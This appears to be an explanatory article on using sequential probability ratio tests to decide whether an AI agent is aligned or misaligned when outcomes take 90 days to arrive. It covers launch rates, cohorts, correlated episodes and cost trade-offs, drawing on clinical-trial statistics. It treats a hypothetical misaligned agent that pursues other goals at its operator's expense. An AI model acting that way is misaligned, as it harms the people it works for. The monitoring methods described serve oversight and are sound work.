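# Sequential testing of AI agents when outcomes arrive after long delays

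## Counting episodes and counting days

Sequential testing is a branch of statistics in which an analyst checks the evidence after every new result and stops as soon as it is strong enough to support a decision. In a fixed-sample test, the analyst sets the number of observations in advance and analyzes the results once, at the end. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the best-known sequential method, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). Analysts have traditionally used it in quality control and clinical trials. Its advantage is that, on average, it reaches a decision with fewer observations than a fixed-sample test with the same error rates.

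A test that needs few observations can still be very slow if each observation takes months to arrive. This problem arises with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code, sending messages or placing orders, because the consequences of those actions may appear long after the task is over.

### An agent whose outcomes take 90 days

Suppose an operator gives an agent a series of complete tasks, called episodes, and scores each episode's single outcome as good or bad. For example, the agent might negotiate supply contracts whose flaws appear only at the next quarterly audit. The operator learns each outcome 90 days after launching the episode.

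The operator wants to know whether the agent is aligned (it pursues the goals its operator set) or misaligned (it pursues something else at their expense). In this example, an aligned agent has bad outcomes in 10% of episodes, through bad luck, and a misaligned agent has them in 20%. The example also assumes that episodes are independent and that the agent's rate of bad outcomes is constant.

One bad outcome is weak evidence of misalignment, because aligned agents produce them too. An aligned agent has a 65% chance of at least one bad outcome in its first ten episodes, and a misaligned agent has an 11% chance of none. The two are still hard to tell apart after twenty episodes. An aligned agent averages two bad outcomes over that span but has about a 13% chance of four or more, while a misaligned agent averages four but has about a 21% chance of two or fewer.

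Any decision rule will therefore sometimes be wrong, and the operator has to choose how often. The false alarm rate, α, is the probability that the test declares an aligned agent misaligned. The miss rate, β, is the probability that it clears a misaligned agent. (Statistics textbooks call a false alarm a type I error and a miss a type II error.) The example uses α = 0.05 and β = 0.10. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses the same limits to illustrate a test for a fall in an agent's pass rate from 90% to 80%.

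### The sequential probability ratio test

The SPRT works with the likelihood ratio: the probability of the results so far if the agent is misaligned, divided by their probability if it is aligned. A bad outcome has probability 0.20 in the one case and 0.10 in the other, so it doubles the ratio. A good outcome has probability 0.80 or 0.90 and shrinks the ratio by about a ninth. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the analyst can keep a running total that starts at zero:

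- for a bad outcome, add ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.693;
- for a good outcome, add ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118.

It takes almost six good outcomes to cancel a bad one. The analyst continues until the total crosses one of two boundaries:

- at ln((1 − β)/α) = ln(0.90/0.05) = ln 18 = 2.89 or above, stop and declare the agent misaligned;
- at ln(β/(1 − α)) = ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25 or below, stop and declare it aligned.

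*Sequential hypothesis testing in online controlled experiments* (Pérez Reverte, 2024) sets out the full argument for the number 18. Every sequence of results that ends at or above the upper boundary is at least 18 times as probable from a misaligned agent as from an aligned one. Summed over all such sequences, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most one eighteenth of the probability of a correct alarm. If correct alarms have probability 0.90, false alarms have probability at most 0.90/18 = 0.05. The same reasoning with the two hypotheses exchanged gives the lower boundary.

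Four bad outcomes in a row bring the total to 2.77, just short of the threshold, and a fifth would end the test. Twenty good outcomes in a row would clear the agent. Most runs are more mixed. Thirty results, five of them bad, give a total of 0.52, so the analyst continues the test.

Wald calculated the average length of a run using what is now called Wald's identity: the expected total at stopping equals the expected change per episode times the expected number of episodes. For a misaligned agent, the expected change is 0.20 × 0.6931 − 0.80 × 0.1178 = 0.0444. The total at stopping is roughly 2.890 with probability 0.90 (a correct alarm) and −2.251 with probability 0.10 (a miss), which averages 2.376. Dividing 2.376 by 0.0444 gives 53.5 episodes. For an aligned agent, the expected change is −0.0367 and the expected total at stopping is 0.05 × 2.890 − 0.95 × 2.251 = −1.994, so the average run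 is about 54 episodes, nearly the same as for a misaligned agent.

The comparison with a fixed-sample test is easy to make, because NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the American standards institute's statistics handbook, happens to work through a case with identical figures. A production line turns out 10% defective items, and its manager wants to detect a rise to 20% with a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%. The formula approximates the count of defectives by a normal distribution:

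N = ((1.645 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 1.282 × √(0.20 × 0.80)) / 0.10)² ≈ 101.

Here 1.645 and 1.282 are the values that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 5% and 10%, respectively. NIST rounds up to 102, and correcting for defectives coming in whole numbers raises the figure to 112. The SPRT needs on average little more than half as many episodes as even the uncorrected 101.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than the SPRT, whichever hypothesis is true. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, this result requires independent and identically distributed observations and boundaries that produce exactly the intended error rates.

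### How far to trust the figure of 54

Wald's figure is slightly low because it assumes the total lands exactly on a boundary when the test stops. The total moves in jumps, so it usually lands a little past the boundary, by an amount called the overshoot. Bartroff and Tartakovsky show that, for a single upper boundary, the expected change per observation times the expected number of observations equals the boundary plus the average overshoot. In the example, the overshoot cannot exceed one jump. At the upper boundary, the overshoot is therefore at most 0.693, which at 0.0444 per episode corresponds to at most 16 episodes, and typically fewer. At the lower boundary, it is at most 0.118, or about three episodes. Wald later derived upper and lower limits for the mean number of observations, which are close together when the expected change per observation is near zero, in *Some Improvements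 in Setting Limits for the Expected Number of Observations Required* (1946).

Overshoot also affects the error rates. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that Wald's boundaries guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than α + β, which is 0.15 here. Either rate alone may slightly exceed its target; false alarms could reach 0.056 and misses 0.105. An operator who needs both limits to hold can widen the boundaries to ln 20 = 3.00 and ln 0.10 = −2.30. By Wald's approximation, this adds about two episodes, which is small compared with the effects of delay.

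A larger reservation is that 54 is an average. The SPRT has no maximum sample size, and a single run can go well past 101 episodes, although Pérez Reverte includes a proof that the probability of a very long run falls exponentially. The average also assumes that the true rate is one of the two the test compares. At a true rate of about 14.5%, the total would have no upward or downward drift, and Wald's second identity for that case gives a mean of roughly 80 episodes, which reduces the saving to about a fifth.

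### The time that the count leaves out

All of these counts assume, though the formulas don't show it, that each result arrives before the next episode starts. If results arrive later, an analyst who stops on the 54th result will already have started a 55th episode. The encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* treats prompt results as a practical condition for using the method. Its example of an unsuitable case is a social or medical policy whose effect takes five years to assess.

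Under the assumption in the running example, an operator would launch one episode, wait 90 days, update the total and launch the next. Fifty-four episodes would take 4,860 days, or more than 13 years. In practice, the operator would launch new episodes while earlier ones were still running, and a higher launch rate would shorten the total wait. The number of episodes would then no longer determine the number of days, so the two counts need separate terms.

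The outcome lag, d, is the time from an episode's launch to the observation of its outcome, 90 days in the example. A pending episode is one that has launched but whose outcome has not yet arrived. The launch rate, λ, is the number of episodes launched per day, and a cohort is a group of episodes launched together. Detection time, T, is the calendar time from the first launch to the test's decision that the agent is either misaligned or aligned. Some operators also have an early signal, a measurement available before the outcome and correlated with it, such as a reviewer's score of the agent's work on the day it finishes.

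When episodes overlap, the operator launches more of them than the test uses. At a steady rate of λ launches per day and a delay of d days, the number of pending episodes settles at λ × d. One launch a day with a 90-day delay means 90 pending episodes after the first three months, which is more than the 54 outcomes the test uses on average. The episodes still pending when a sequential test decides to stop are its overrun. Their outcomes arrive too late to influence the decision, and stopping does not prevent any harm they cause.

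Clinical trials have long faced the same difficulty. Many use group-sequential designs, in which researchers analyse the results at a few planned points and may stop at any of them. The usual measure of such a design is its expected sample size, and Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay on the efficiency of two-arm group-sequential trials*, observe that the standard formula treats every outcome as immediate. The formula leaves out patients who have joined the trial but have no result yet, whom they call "pipeline" participants. They describe a trial with analyses after 66, 134 and 200 patients, where an equivalent fixed-sample trial would need 196. Each outcome takes a year to observe and eight patients join each month, so another 96 patients have enrolled by the time the first 66 outcomes are in. If the trial stops there, the formula gives a sample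 size of 66 and a saving of 130 patients against the fixed design, but 162 have joined and the real saving is 34.

The delay does much less damage to the trial's duration. Mukherjee and colleagues derive that, when recruitment is steady and never pauses, the expected duration equals the outcome delay plus the time needed to recruit the expected sample. The delay is therefore added once, rather than once per patient as in the 13-year version of the agent test. How much the delay matters depends on the delay ratio, r, which is the outcome delay divided by the time needed to launch the largest planned sample. In the trial just described, the delay is 12 months and recruitment takes about two years, so r is roughly 0.5.

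### Testing and earning

An operator with two agents to choose from may want as few bad outcomes as possible while finding out which agent is better. This is a bandit problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Each trial goes to one of several options, and the learner sees only that option's result. A bandit method tries to limit bad outcomes during the trials, whereas a test limits the error rates of its final decision and does not count the bad outcomes along the way. The standard measure of performance is regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best option every time. If one agent has bad outcomes in 10% of episodes and the other in 20%, every hundred episodes that go to the worse agent add ten bad outcomes to the regret, on average. A good bandit method therefore shifts episodes towards whichever agent looks better so far, and it may finish with little evidence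 about the other one.

Medical statisticians pursue a similar aim with response-adaptive randomisation, which uses the results so far to change the chance that the next patient receives each treatment. The basic theory assumes that outcomes are complete and available immediately, according to *Response-adaptive randomization* (2014). The method can tolerate some delay, since researchers can update the allocation whenever a result comes in, but *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) rules it out for trials in which every outcome arrives after the last patient has joined. An operator who launches all episodes within the first 90 days has the same problem, because no outcome arrives in time to change any episode's assignment.

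## How launch rate and cohort size change detection time

In the running example, the SPRT needs about 54 episodes on average and the fixed-sample test needs 101. How many days those episodes take depends on when the operator launches them.

### From episodes to days

When each launch waits for the previous outcome, the detection time is

T = N × d.

An operator who does not wait can launch λ episodes a day. The first starts on day 0 and the Nth starts (N − 1)/λ days later. The Nth outcome arrives after a further d days, at (N − 1)/λ + d. Ignoring the one missing launch interval,

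T ≈ N/λ + d.

The number of episodes N in a sequential test isn't known in advance, but because T is linear in N, the formula still gives the average T from the average N. With a fixed lag, outcomes arrive in launch order, so the test processes the same sequence of results as it would without delay and stops at the same episode. Mukherjee and colleagues derive an expected duration of the same form for group-sequential trials. Hampson and Jennison, in *Group sequential tests for delayed responses*, use this form for fixed-sample trials, with patients recruited per day in place of λ.

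The table below applies the two formulas to the running example, assuming independent episodes and a lag of exactly 90 days.

| Launch schedule | SPRT (54 episodes on average) | Fixed-sample test (101 episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, waiting for each outcome | 4,860 days | 9,090 days |
| 1 a day | 144 days | 191 days |
| 10 a day | 95 days | 100 days |
| 100 a day | about 90.5 days | about 91 days |

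Most of the improvement comes from letting episodes overlap. Launching one episode a day, instead of waiting for each to finish before launching the next, cuts the SPRT's average detection time from more than 13 years to less than five months. Launching faster than that gains little more, because T can't fall below the 90 days it takes for the first outcome to arrive.

Launching episodes faster shortens only the N/λ part of the formula. Raising the rate by one episode a day saves roughly N/λ² days (the derivative of N/λ), so the benefit falls with the square of the rate. For the SPRT, going from one launch a day to two saves 27 days, going from ten to eleven saves half a day, and going from 100 to 101 saves about eight minutes.

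The sequential test's lead over the fixed-sample test also shrinks as the launch rate rises. Both detection times include the same lag, so they differ by only (101 − 54)/λ = 47/λ days. That is 47 days at one launch a day, 4.7 days at ten and about 11 hours at a hundred. At a hundred launches a day, the simpler fixed-sample test therefore gives an answer almost as soon as the sequential test.

The delay itself does not reduce the number of days a sequential design saves over a fixed-sample one. Hampson and Jennison give an example based on a stroke trial that recruits one patient a day, with 90 days to each outcome and 30 more for cleaning the data. The fixed-sample trial lasts 484 days, and the sequential design they optimised for speed lasts 360 on average, a saving of 124 days. With immediate outcomes, the two would last 364 and 241 days, a saving of 123. The delay does reduce the proportion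 saved, from about a third of the fixed trial's length to about a quarter.

### Episodes still pending when the test stops

A higher launch rate also increases the overrun, which is the λd episodes still pending when the test stops. The operator has launched N + λd episodes by then. At one launch a day, the SPRT stops after 54 outcomes on average, but the operator has already launched 144 episodes, 43 more than the fixed-sample test needs. At ten a day, the overrun is 900 episodes.

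The sequential test therefore saves episodes only while 54 + λd is less than 101, or λd is below about 47. With a 90-day lag, that means launching fewer than 0.52 episodes a day, or roughly one every two days. At that rate, the SPRT stops on average on about day 193, which is also when a fixed-sample test would launch its last episode. A sequential test that stops after that day saves no launches.

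Hampson and Jennison describe such an overrun in the ASCLEPIOS stroke trial, whose monitoring board recommended closing recruitment after 140 responses. Another 89 patients had incomplete records because of the 90-day lag and slow data transfer, and the researchers continued to treat and follow them. Hampson and Jennison also cite a trial in which halving the recruitment rate and measuring the outcome after 12 weeks instead of 26 would reduce the number of pending patients from 208 to 48. Those figures match λd exactly for recruitment rates of eight patients a week (8 × 26) and four a week (4 × 12). They warn that slower recruitment also delays the decision.

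An operator can limit the overrun by setting a maximum number of launches. Mukherjee and colleagues count pending patients as the smaller of λd and the number of places left before the maximum. With a maximum of 101 and one launch a day, the operator in the agent test would have launched every episode by day 100, before the average stop on day 144. The operator would save no episodes but keep nearly all of the 47-day lead.

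Capping the sample size changes the error rates, because a run that is still undecided at the last outcome must end in a decision. Hampson and Jennison set the maximum about 10% above the sample size of a fixed-sample test to make up for the power lost through early stopping. How many launches are worth the risk is a separate problem, because each pending episode of a misaligned agent has a 20% chance of a bad outcome.

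The overrun can help expose a false alarm. Suppose the SPRT raises one at one launch a day, with its running total just above 2.89. Because the agent is aligned, the 90 pending results would lower the total by an average of 0.0367 each, or about 3.3 together, bringing it to around zero. Waiting for them would expose most false alarms but would take another 90 days, during which the operator could stop launching. In Hampson and Jennison's designs, researchers close recruitment at an interim analysis, wait for the pending results and then decide using all the data.

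### Launching in cohorts

Many operators will find it easier to launch episodes in groups. If the operator waits for each cohort's outcomes before launching the next, k cohorts take

T = k × d.

If the operator launches a cohort every g days without waiting, the last one starts after (k − 1)g days and

T = (k − 1)g + d.

This second formula covers all the earlier schedules. A single cohort takes d days. Cohorts of one episode launched every 1/λ days give steady launching, and cohorts of one launched every d days give the 13-year version. Clinical trial designers face the same choice when they decide whether to pause recruitment at an interim analysis. Mukherjee and colleagues write that pausing lengthens the trial, while continuing may enrol many patients unnecessarily if the analysis shows that the trial should stop.

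Suppose the operator splits the 101 episodes into cohorts of 50 and 51 and applies the SPRT's boundaries once, after the first cohort. If 11 or more of the first 50 outcomes are bad, the total is above 2.89 and the operator declares the agent misaligned. If four or fewer are bad, the total is below −2.25 and the operator clears the agent. If five to ten are bad, the operator can't decide yet. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of a decision at this point is about 44%, whether the agent is aligned or misaligned.

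If the operator launches the second cohort only when the first is inconclusive, the test takes 90 or 180 days, with an average of about 141 days and 79 episodes. If the operator launches the second cohort a week after the first, the test takes 90 or 97 days and averages 94, but it always uses all 101 episodes. Waiting for the first result uses 22 fewer episodes on average but takes about 47 days longer. Launching everything on the first day would take 90 days and also use 101 episodes.

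The two-cohort test also needs a rule for the second look. Declaring the agent misaligned if 16 or more of 101 outcomes are bad gives a false alarm rate of about 4.5% and a miss rate of about 12%. The miss rate is slightly above its 10% target because 101 is the uncorrected sample size.

If cohorts launch closer together than the outcome lag, the operator can't use one cohort's results to plan the next. With a 90-day lag and a cohort every week, the operator launches 13 cohorts before the first outcome arrives. On the calculations so far, there is no reason to spread these cohorts out, because launching them all at once would use the same number of episodes and finish sooner.

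### Why staggering can add information

Those calculations treat episodes as independent. But episodes launched together may share a model version, a server fault, a broken tool or an unusual week in the market. If the shared condition is bad, many of them fail for the same reason, so the operator learns less from each.

The usual measure of this dependence is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the correlation between two outcomes from the same group. If each outcome has variance σ², the sum of n outcomes has variance nσ² from the individual terms and n(n − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. The variance of their average is therefore

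(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the number of independent episodes that would measure the rate equally well:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Researchers use this correction when they randomise whole classrooms or hospital departments instead of individuals. The guide *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* puts ρ at 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching at clinical sites. With ρ = 0.05 and groups of 20, it calculates a design effect of 1.95, so a trial needs almost twice as many people. The simple formula assumes equal group sizes. The review *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* lists extensions for unequal groups and more complicated designs.

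With ρ = 0.05, a burst of 100 episodes is equivalent to 100/5.95, or about 17, independent ones. A larger burst hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20. Ten cohorts of 10 do much better if the cohorts run under independent conditions. Each cohort is then equivalent to 10/1.45 = 6.9 independent episodes, and the ten together to about 69.

Even a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to large swings in the underlying rate. If an aligned agent averages 10% bad outcomes, its rate would vary across conditions with a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.10 × 0.90), or 6.7 percentage points. A burst launched in a bad week could easily have a true rate near 20%, and more episodes from the same week would only measure that week's rate more precisely.

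Correlation between episodes launched together raises the error rates. Suppose the operator launches 101 episodes on one day and declares the agent misaligned at 16 or more bad outcomes. The false alarm rate for an aligned agent would be about 4% if the episodes were independent, but about 20% with ρ = 0.05 (assuming the rate of bad outcomes follows a beta distribution, a standard choice). With 100 episodes in ten independent cohorts, the false alarm rate is roughly 7%.

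The next table compares ways of launching 100 episodes when outcomes arrive after 90 days. The effective numbers are calculated with ρ = 0.05 within a cohort and no correlation between cohorts.

| Schedule for 100 episodes | Last outcome | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| One burst | day 90 | 17 |
| Two cohorts of 50, a week apart | day 97 | 29 |
| Ten cohorts of 10, a day apart | day 99 | 69 |
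| Ten cohorts of 10, a week apart | day 153 | 69 |
| Ten cohorts of 10, each waiting for the last | day 900 | 69 |
| One episode a day | day 189 | 100 |

Under these assumptions, the fastest row of the earlier detection-time table is misleading. An operator who launches 101 episodes in a single day has the outcomes on day 91 but less than a fifth of the evidence the test requires. An operator who launches ten a day could make up for the correlation with about 146 episodes and have an answer in roughly 105 days, provided that conditions change from day to day.

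In *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018) tested the same idea in animal research, using simulations based on 440 studies of treatments for stroke, heart attack and breast cancer. Larger samples from one laboratory made the estimates of treatment effects less accurate. Spreading the same number of animals over two to four laboratories raised the chance that a confidence interval contains the true effect (the coverage probability) by up to 42 percentage points.

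Testing at different times can vary an experiment's conditions, much as testing in different laboratories does. In *Heterogenising study samples across testing time improves reproducibility of behavioural data*, two strains of mice behaved very differently in the morning and at noon but not in the afternoon. In *Improving reproducibility in animal research by splitting the study population*, von Kortzfleisch, Karp and colleagues (2020) therefore divided one experiment into "mini-experiments" a few weeks apart, much like launching staggered cohorts. Neither study involved a long wait for outcomes, so they bear on the value of varied conditions, not on detection time.

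### How much do agent episodes share?

The value ρ = 0.05 comes from teaching trials, and the right value for AI agents could be much lower or higher. At ρ = 0.01, a burst of 100 episodes would provide as much information as about 50 independent episodes, instead of 17.

In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for about three months. They attribute about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly cycles and advise researchers to spread measurements over at least a full week.

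That evidence is weaker than it looks. The analysis tested each frequency at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. Its resolution gives about 88 frequencies, so chance alone would produce about four significant results, and there were six. The shared effect can also be checked from the published figures. Single scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent scores should have a variance of 0.26²/10, or about 0.0068. The published 20% figure implies a variance of about 0.0069. That leaves almost no variance for conditions shared within a time slot to explain, and the implied ρ is about 0.002, too small to distinguish from zero.

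*Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports similar stability for agents. Its authors ran a GPT-4.1 agent on a data-analysis task over five days, including a weekend. Responses came faster at the weekend, but average performance among successful runs changed little. Five runs failed on the Monday and four on the Wednesday, which they consider normal fluctuation. Five days are too few to rule out moderate effects.

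The computers an agent works on can matter more than the date. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes tests of one model on the same programming tasks under six resource settings. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. If an agent's rate of bad outcomes differed by as much between two equally common set-ups, with 7% in one and 13% in the other, ρ would be 0.03²/0.09 = 0.01. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because response times varied, but did not measure the effect. They recommend running such tests at several times and on several days.

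Slow responses can make an agent run out of time even when its model hasn't changed. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic says it never lowers model quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

Outcomes depend on each other far more when runs repeat the same task than when they share a launch date. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times on each question from two benchmarks, one of multi-step tasks with tools and one of document retrieval. The intraclass correlation between runs on the same question ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. At those values, 100 runs of a single task provide only as much information as one to three independent tasks.

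Staggering does not help if every cohort repeats that task. Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of runs, using more tasks with fewer repeats always gives a more precise estimate of average performance. In their example of 400 runs, the standard error is 68% lower with 100 tasks repeated four times each than with ten tasks repeated 40 times each.

### When separate cohorts are not independent

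Cohorts launched at different times can still have conditions in common. If two episodes from different cohorts have correlation ρ′, the effective number for n episodes in cohorts of m becomes

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ + (n − m)ρ′).

For ten cohorts of 10 with ρ = 0.05, even a ρ′ of 0.02 reduces the effective number from 69 to 31. If ρ′ equals ρ, the effective number is no higher than for a single burst of 100.

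A long-lasting fault can produce this kind of correlation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worse in 2026. The first, a reduction in the agent's default reasoning effort, lasted from March 4 to April 7. The second, a bug that deleted the agent's earlier reasoning in some sessions, lasted from March 26 to April 10. The third, an instruction to write more briefly, lasted from April 16 to April 20. An operator launching a cohort of Claude Code episodes every week could have launched five in a row under the first change, with the later ones also exposed to the second.

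The changes did not affect operators who used the models directly through Anthropic's API. Operators who used the product had trouble noticing the problem. Anthropic had difficulty distinguishing early complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. An operator can at least record the product version and settings for every episode and check whether bad outcomes cluster around a change.

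Long lags also give conditions after launch more time to affect outcomes. Two cohorts of supply contracts negotiated a week apart spend 83 of their 90 days in the same market, so a supplier's collapse during that time can worsen the outcomes of both. Staggering launches by a week therefore protects against a bad launch day but does little about problems that last a whole quarter. To give each cohort a separate 90-day period, the operator would have to set g equal to d, and ten cohorts would again take 900 days.

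## Mathematical results on how many episodes to launch

An operator choosing a launch rate must weigh a faster decision against a larger overrun. Statisticians have studied versions of this problem since the 1960s, mostly with medical experiments in mind.

### Using the results that arrive late

An operator who stops launching episodes still receives the outcomes of the pending ones. According to Hampson and Jennison, Anderson (1964) showed that the final choice between two hypotheses should be made with a likelihood ratio test on all the data, including the late results.

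For a given false alarm rate, a rule with a single cutoff on the likelihood ratio catches the most misaligned agents. The ratio is the probability of the results if the agent is misaligned, divided by their probability if it is aligned. Suppose a rule declares the agent misaligned after results with a ratio of 2 but clears it after results with a ratio of 5. The operator could reverse the decision for some results of each kind, keeping the false alarm rate the same, and would catch more misaligned agents. The rule for stopping launches doesn't change the ratio, because it depends only on the results seen so far and so affects both probabilities by the same factor.

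In the running example, suppose the operator launches one episode a day and the SPRT crosses its upper boundary at the 54th result, with 12 bad outcomes and another 90 results pending. If the operator considers the two errors equally serious and the two hypotheses equally likely at the start, the cutoff is a likelihood ratio of 1, which corresponds to 21 bad outcomes among all 144. The alarm therefore stands if at least nine of the pending outcomes are bad, and is reversed otherwise.

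Anderson used the SPRT to decide when to stop taking observations. He called finding the best stopping rule an interesting but difficult problem, and did not solve it. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that the SPRT needs the fewest observations, but their proof doesn't solve Anderson's problem because it counts only the observations used by the time the test stops.

### Keeping a stock of pending episodes

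Ehrenfeld (1970), in *On a Scheduling Problem in Sequential Analysis*, looked for the best stopping rule and the best launching rule together. In his model, each experiment has a fixed cost, as does each unit of time before the decision, and a wrong decision incurs a loss. The experimenter may stop at any time and act on the results already in, or continue and choose how many more experiments to start.

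The delays in the model follow an exponential distribution with a known average. This distribution is memoryless, so an experiment that has been running for 80 days has the same expected remaining wait as one that started this morning. The experimenter can therefore ignore how long each experiment has been running and need only track n, the number of results outstanding, and π, the current probability that the first hypothesis is true (here, that the agent is aligned). Neither changes while the experimenter waits, so there is no reason to revise a decision until the next result arrives.

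With an average delay of 90 days and n episodes pending, the next result arrives after 90/n days on average, which is nine days with ten pending and one day with 90. An eleventh pending episode shortens the wait by about 20 hours, but a ninety-first shortens it by only about 16 minutes. Since every episode costs the same, adding another eventually stops being worthwhile.

Ehrenfeld first kept the SPRT's stopping rule, which continues while π lies between two fixed limits. He proved that the best launching rule then has a target level, z(π), which depends on the current probability and never exceeds a fixed bound. The number to launch is

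max[0, z(π) − n].

If the target is 60 pending episodes and there are 45, the operator launches 15 more. If a new result lowers the target to 40, the operator launches nothing until fewer than 40 are pending. Ehrenfeld approximated the target numerically using dynamic programming, which works out the value of each decision from the values of the decisions that may follow it.

He noted a similarity to inventory theory, the study of how much stock a business should hold. A shop with a target of 60 items orders enough to get back to 60 and orders nothing when it has more. In a test, the stock is the set of pending episodes, and each arriving result removes one. The operator's target changes with the evidence, and they can't take back episodes they have already launched.

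When Ehrenfeld also optimised the stopping rule, the limits on π came to depend on n. An operator with 50 pending episodes can do at least as well by continuing as one with 40, because the first operator could ignore the extra ten. The loss from deciding immediately is the same for both. A larger number of pending episodes can therefore widen the range of probabilities in which waiting is worthwhile, but cannot narrow it. An operator with few episodes pending might reasonably act on evidence that an operator with many pending would want to check against further results.

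The launching rule now has two levels, z₁(π) and z₂(π). An operator with z₁ or fewer episodes pending launches enough to reach z₁, and an operator with z₂ or more launches none. If n can take fractional values, as in a continuous approximation, the two levels can be equal, and the simple restocking rule applies again. Ehrenfeld also proved that the optimal procedure is certain to stop eventually.

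### Putting a price on days and episodes

The outcomes in the running example all take exactly 90 days, so Ehrenfeld's results don't apply directly. Linear costs still give a simple answer. Let each day before the decision cost w and each episode cost c. Steady launching takes N/λ + d days, as calculated earlier, and uses N + λd episodes, including the overrun. The total cost, not counting wrong decisions, is

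w(N/λ + d) + c(N + λd).

Raising λ reduces the first part and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest rate:

λ = √(wN/(cd)).

Suppose a day of waiting costs as much as 100 episodes, so w = 100c. With N = 54 and d = 90, the best rate is √60, or about 7.7 episodes a day. The SPRT then takes 97 days on average, and the operator launches about 751 episodes, of which 697 are still pending when the test ends. The total cost is about 10,450c.

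A single batch of 101 episodes costs less. It takes 90 days and costs about 9,100c, of which 9,000c is for the time and 101c is for the episodes. The first outcome of the sequential test also takes 90 days to arrive, and by then the operator has launched almost seven times as many episodes as the batch contains.

Anderson's final test would widen the gap, because an operator who stops launching on day 97 and then waits for every pending result adds another 90 days, or 9,000c. The batch adds no further wait, since nothing is pending once its results come in.

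Sequential designs become worthwhile when an episode costs a lot compared with a day of waiting. The next table gives the average total cost of four schedules, in units of the cost of one episode. The two-cohort schedule is the earlier 50-then-51 design, which waits between cohorts and averages about 141 days and 79 episodes. The four schedules have similar but not identical error rates.

| Cost of a day, in episodes | Single batch of 101 | Two cohorts, waiting between them | Steady launching at the best rate | One at a time |
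|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,101 | 14,179 | 10,448 | 486,054 |
| 1 | 191 | 220 | 283 | 4,914 |
| 0.1 | 110 | 93 | 107 | 540 |
| 0.01 | 102 | 80 | 69 | 103 |

The two-cohort schedule becomes cheaper than the batch when an episode costs more than about 2.3 days of waiting. Steady launching is the cheapest of the four schedules only when an episode costs more than about 27 days of waiting. Even then, the best launch rate is low. In the bottom row it is one episode every 13 days, and the test takes more than two years.

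The distribution of delays matters as much as their average length. If delays were exponentially distributed with a mean of 90 days, about 1.1% of pending outcomes would arrive each day, starting with the first. An operator who kept 697 episodes pending would receive nearly eight results a day and reach the 54th after about a week instead of 97 days. At w = 100c, the cost would fall from about 10,450c to 1,450c, well below the cost of waiting 90 days for a batch. This assumes the delay is unrelated to the result. If bad outcomes arrived sooner than good ones, the first week's results would make any agent look worse than it is.

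### When a large batch is not free to launch

The case for the batch of 101 depends on the assumptions that the episodes are independent, that the operator can run them all at once at no extra cost, and that a bad outcome does no harm. Episodes launched on the same day may not be independent, as discussed earlier.

Alban, Chick and Forster (2023), in *Value-based clinical trials*, optimise a trial's recruitment rate and length together for a fixed outcome delay, whereas earlier work usually optimised only the sample size. They prove that recruiting as fast as allowed is always an optimal choice if the set-up cost doesn't depend on the recruitment rate. If faster recruitment costs more to set up and a late decision benefits fewer patients, the trial's designers have to choose the rate and the length together.

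They applied the model to ProFHER, a British trial that compared surgery to slings for treating broken shoulders. They used the number of patients at each hospital to estimate a set-up cost of £480,000 plus 766 × r^3.06 pounds, where r is the number of patients recruited per month. The second term rises steeply because a faster trial has to add hospitals that contribute fewer patients. It is about £0.4 million at the actual rate of 7.8 patients a month and about £1 million at 10.5.

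The actual trial recruited for 32 months. When the model counts treatment benefits only until 15 years after the trial starts, the optimum is 4.7 months at 10.5 patients a month, or about 50 patients instead of 250. In the model, this design is worth £85 million, £15 million more than the actual one. With a one-year outcome delay, recruitment would end more than seven months before the first outcome, so even with costly capacity the best fixed design here is close to a single batch. Recruiting about 50 patients maximises expected value but doesn't guarantee any particular false alarm or miss rate. The optimum also depends on how much value is lost by deciding late. If the number of future patients doesn't shrink as the trial gets longer, the optimum is 8.1 months, and the actual design is worth less than that optimum by under £5 million.

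The agent test can include capacity in the same way. Suppose the operator pays s to raise capacity by one launch per day, and each day of delay costs w. For a batch of 101 episodes, the launch rate that minimizes total cost is then √(101w/s) per day. If s equals w, this is about ten launches a day, and the last outcome arrives around day 100.

### Counting the harm from pending episodes

Bad outcomes can cost far more than running the episodes. At one launch a day, the operator has 90 episodes pending when the test exposes a misaligned agent, and on average 18 of them will end badly, nine more than with an aligned agent. Stopping the test may not prevent any of these bad outcomes. In the supply-contract example, the agent has already signed the contracts, so the operator can reduce the damage only by finding the flaws or renegotiating before the audit.

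Let each bad outcome cost h. An episode run by a misaligned agent then costs c + 0.20h on average, and the best steady rate becomes

λ = √(wN/((c + 0.20h)d)).

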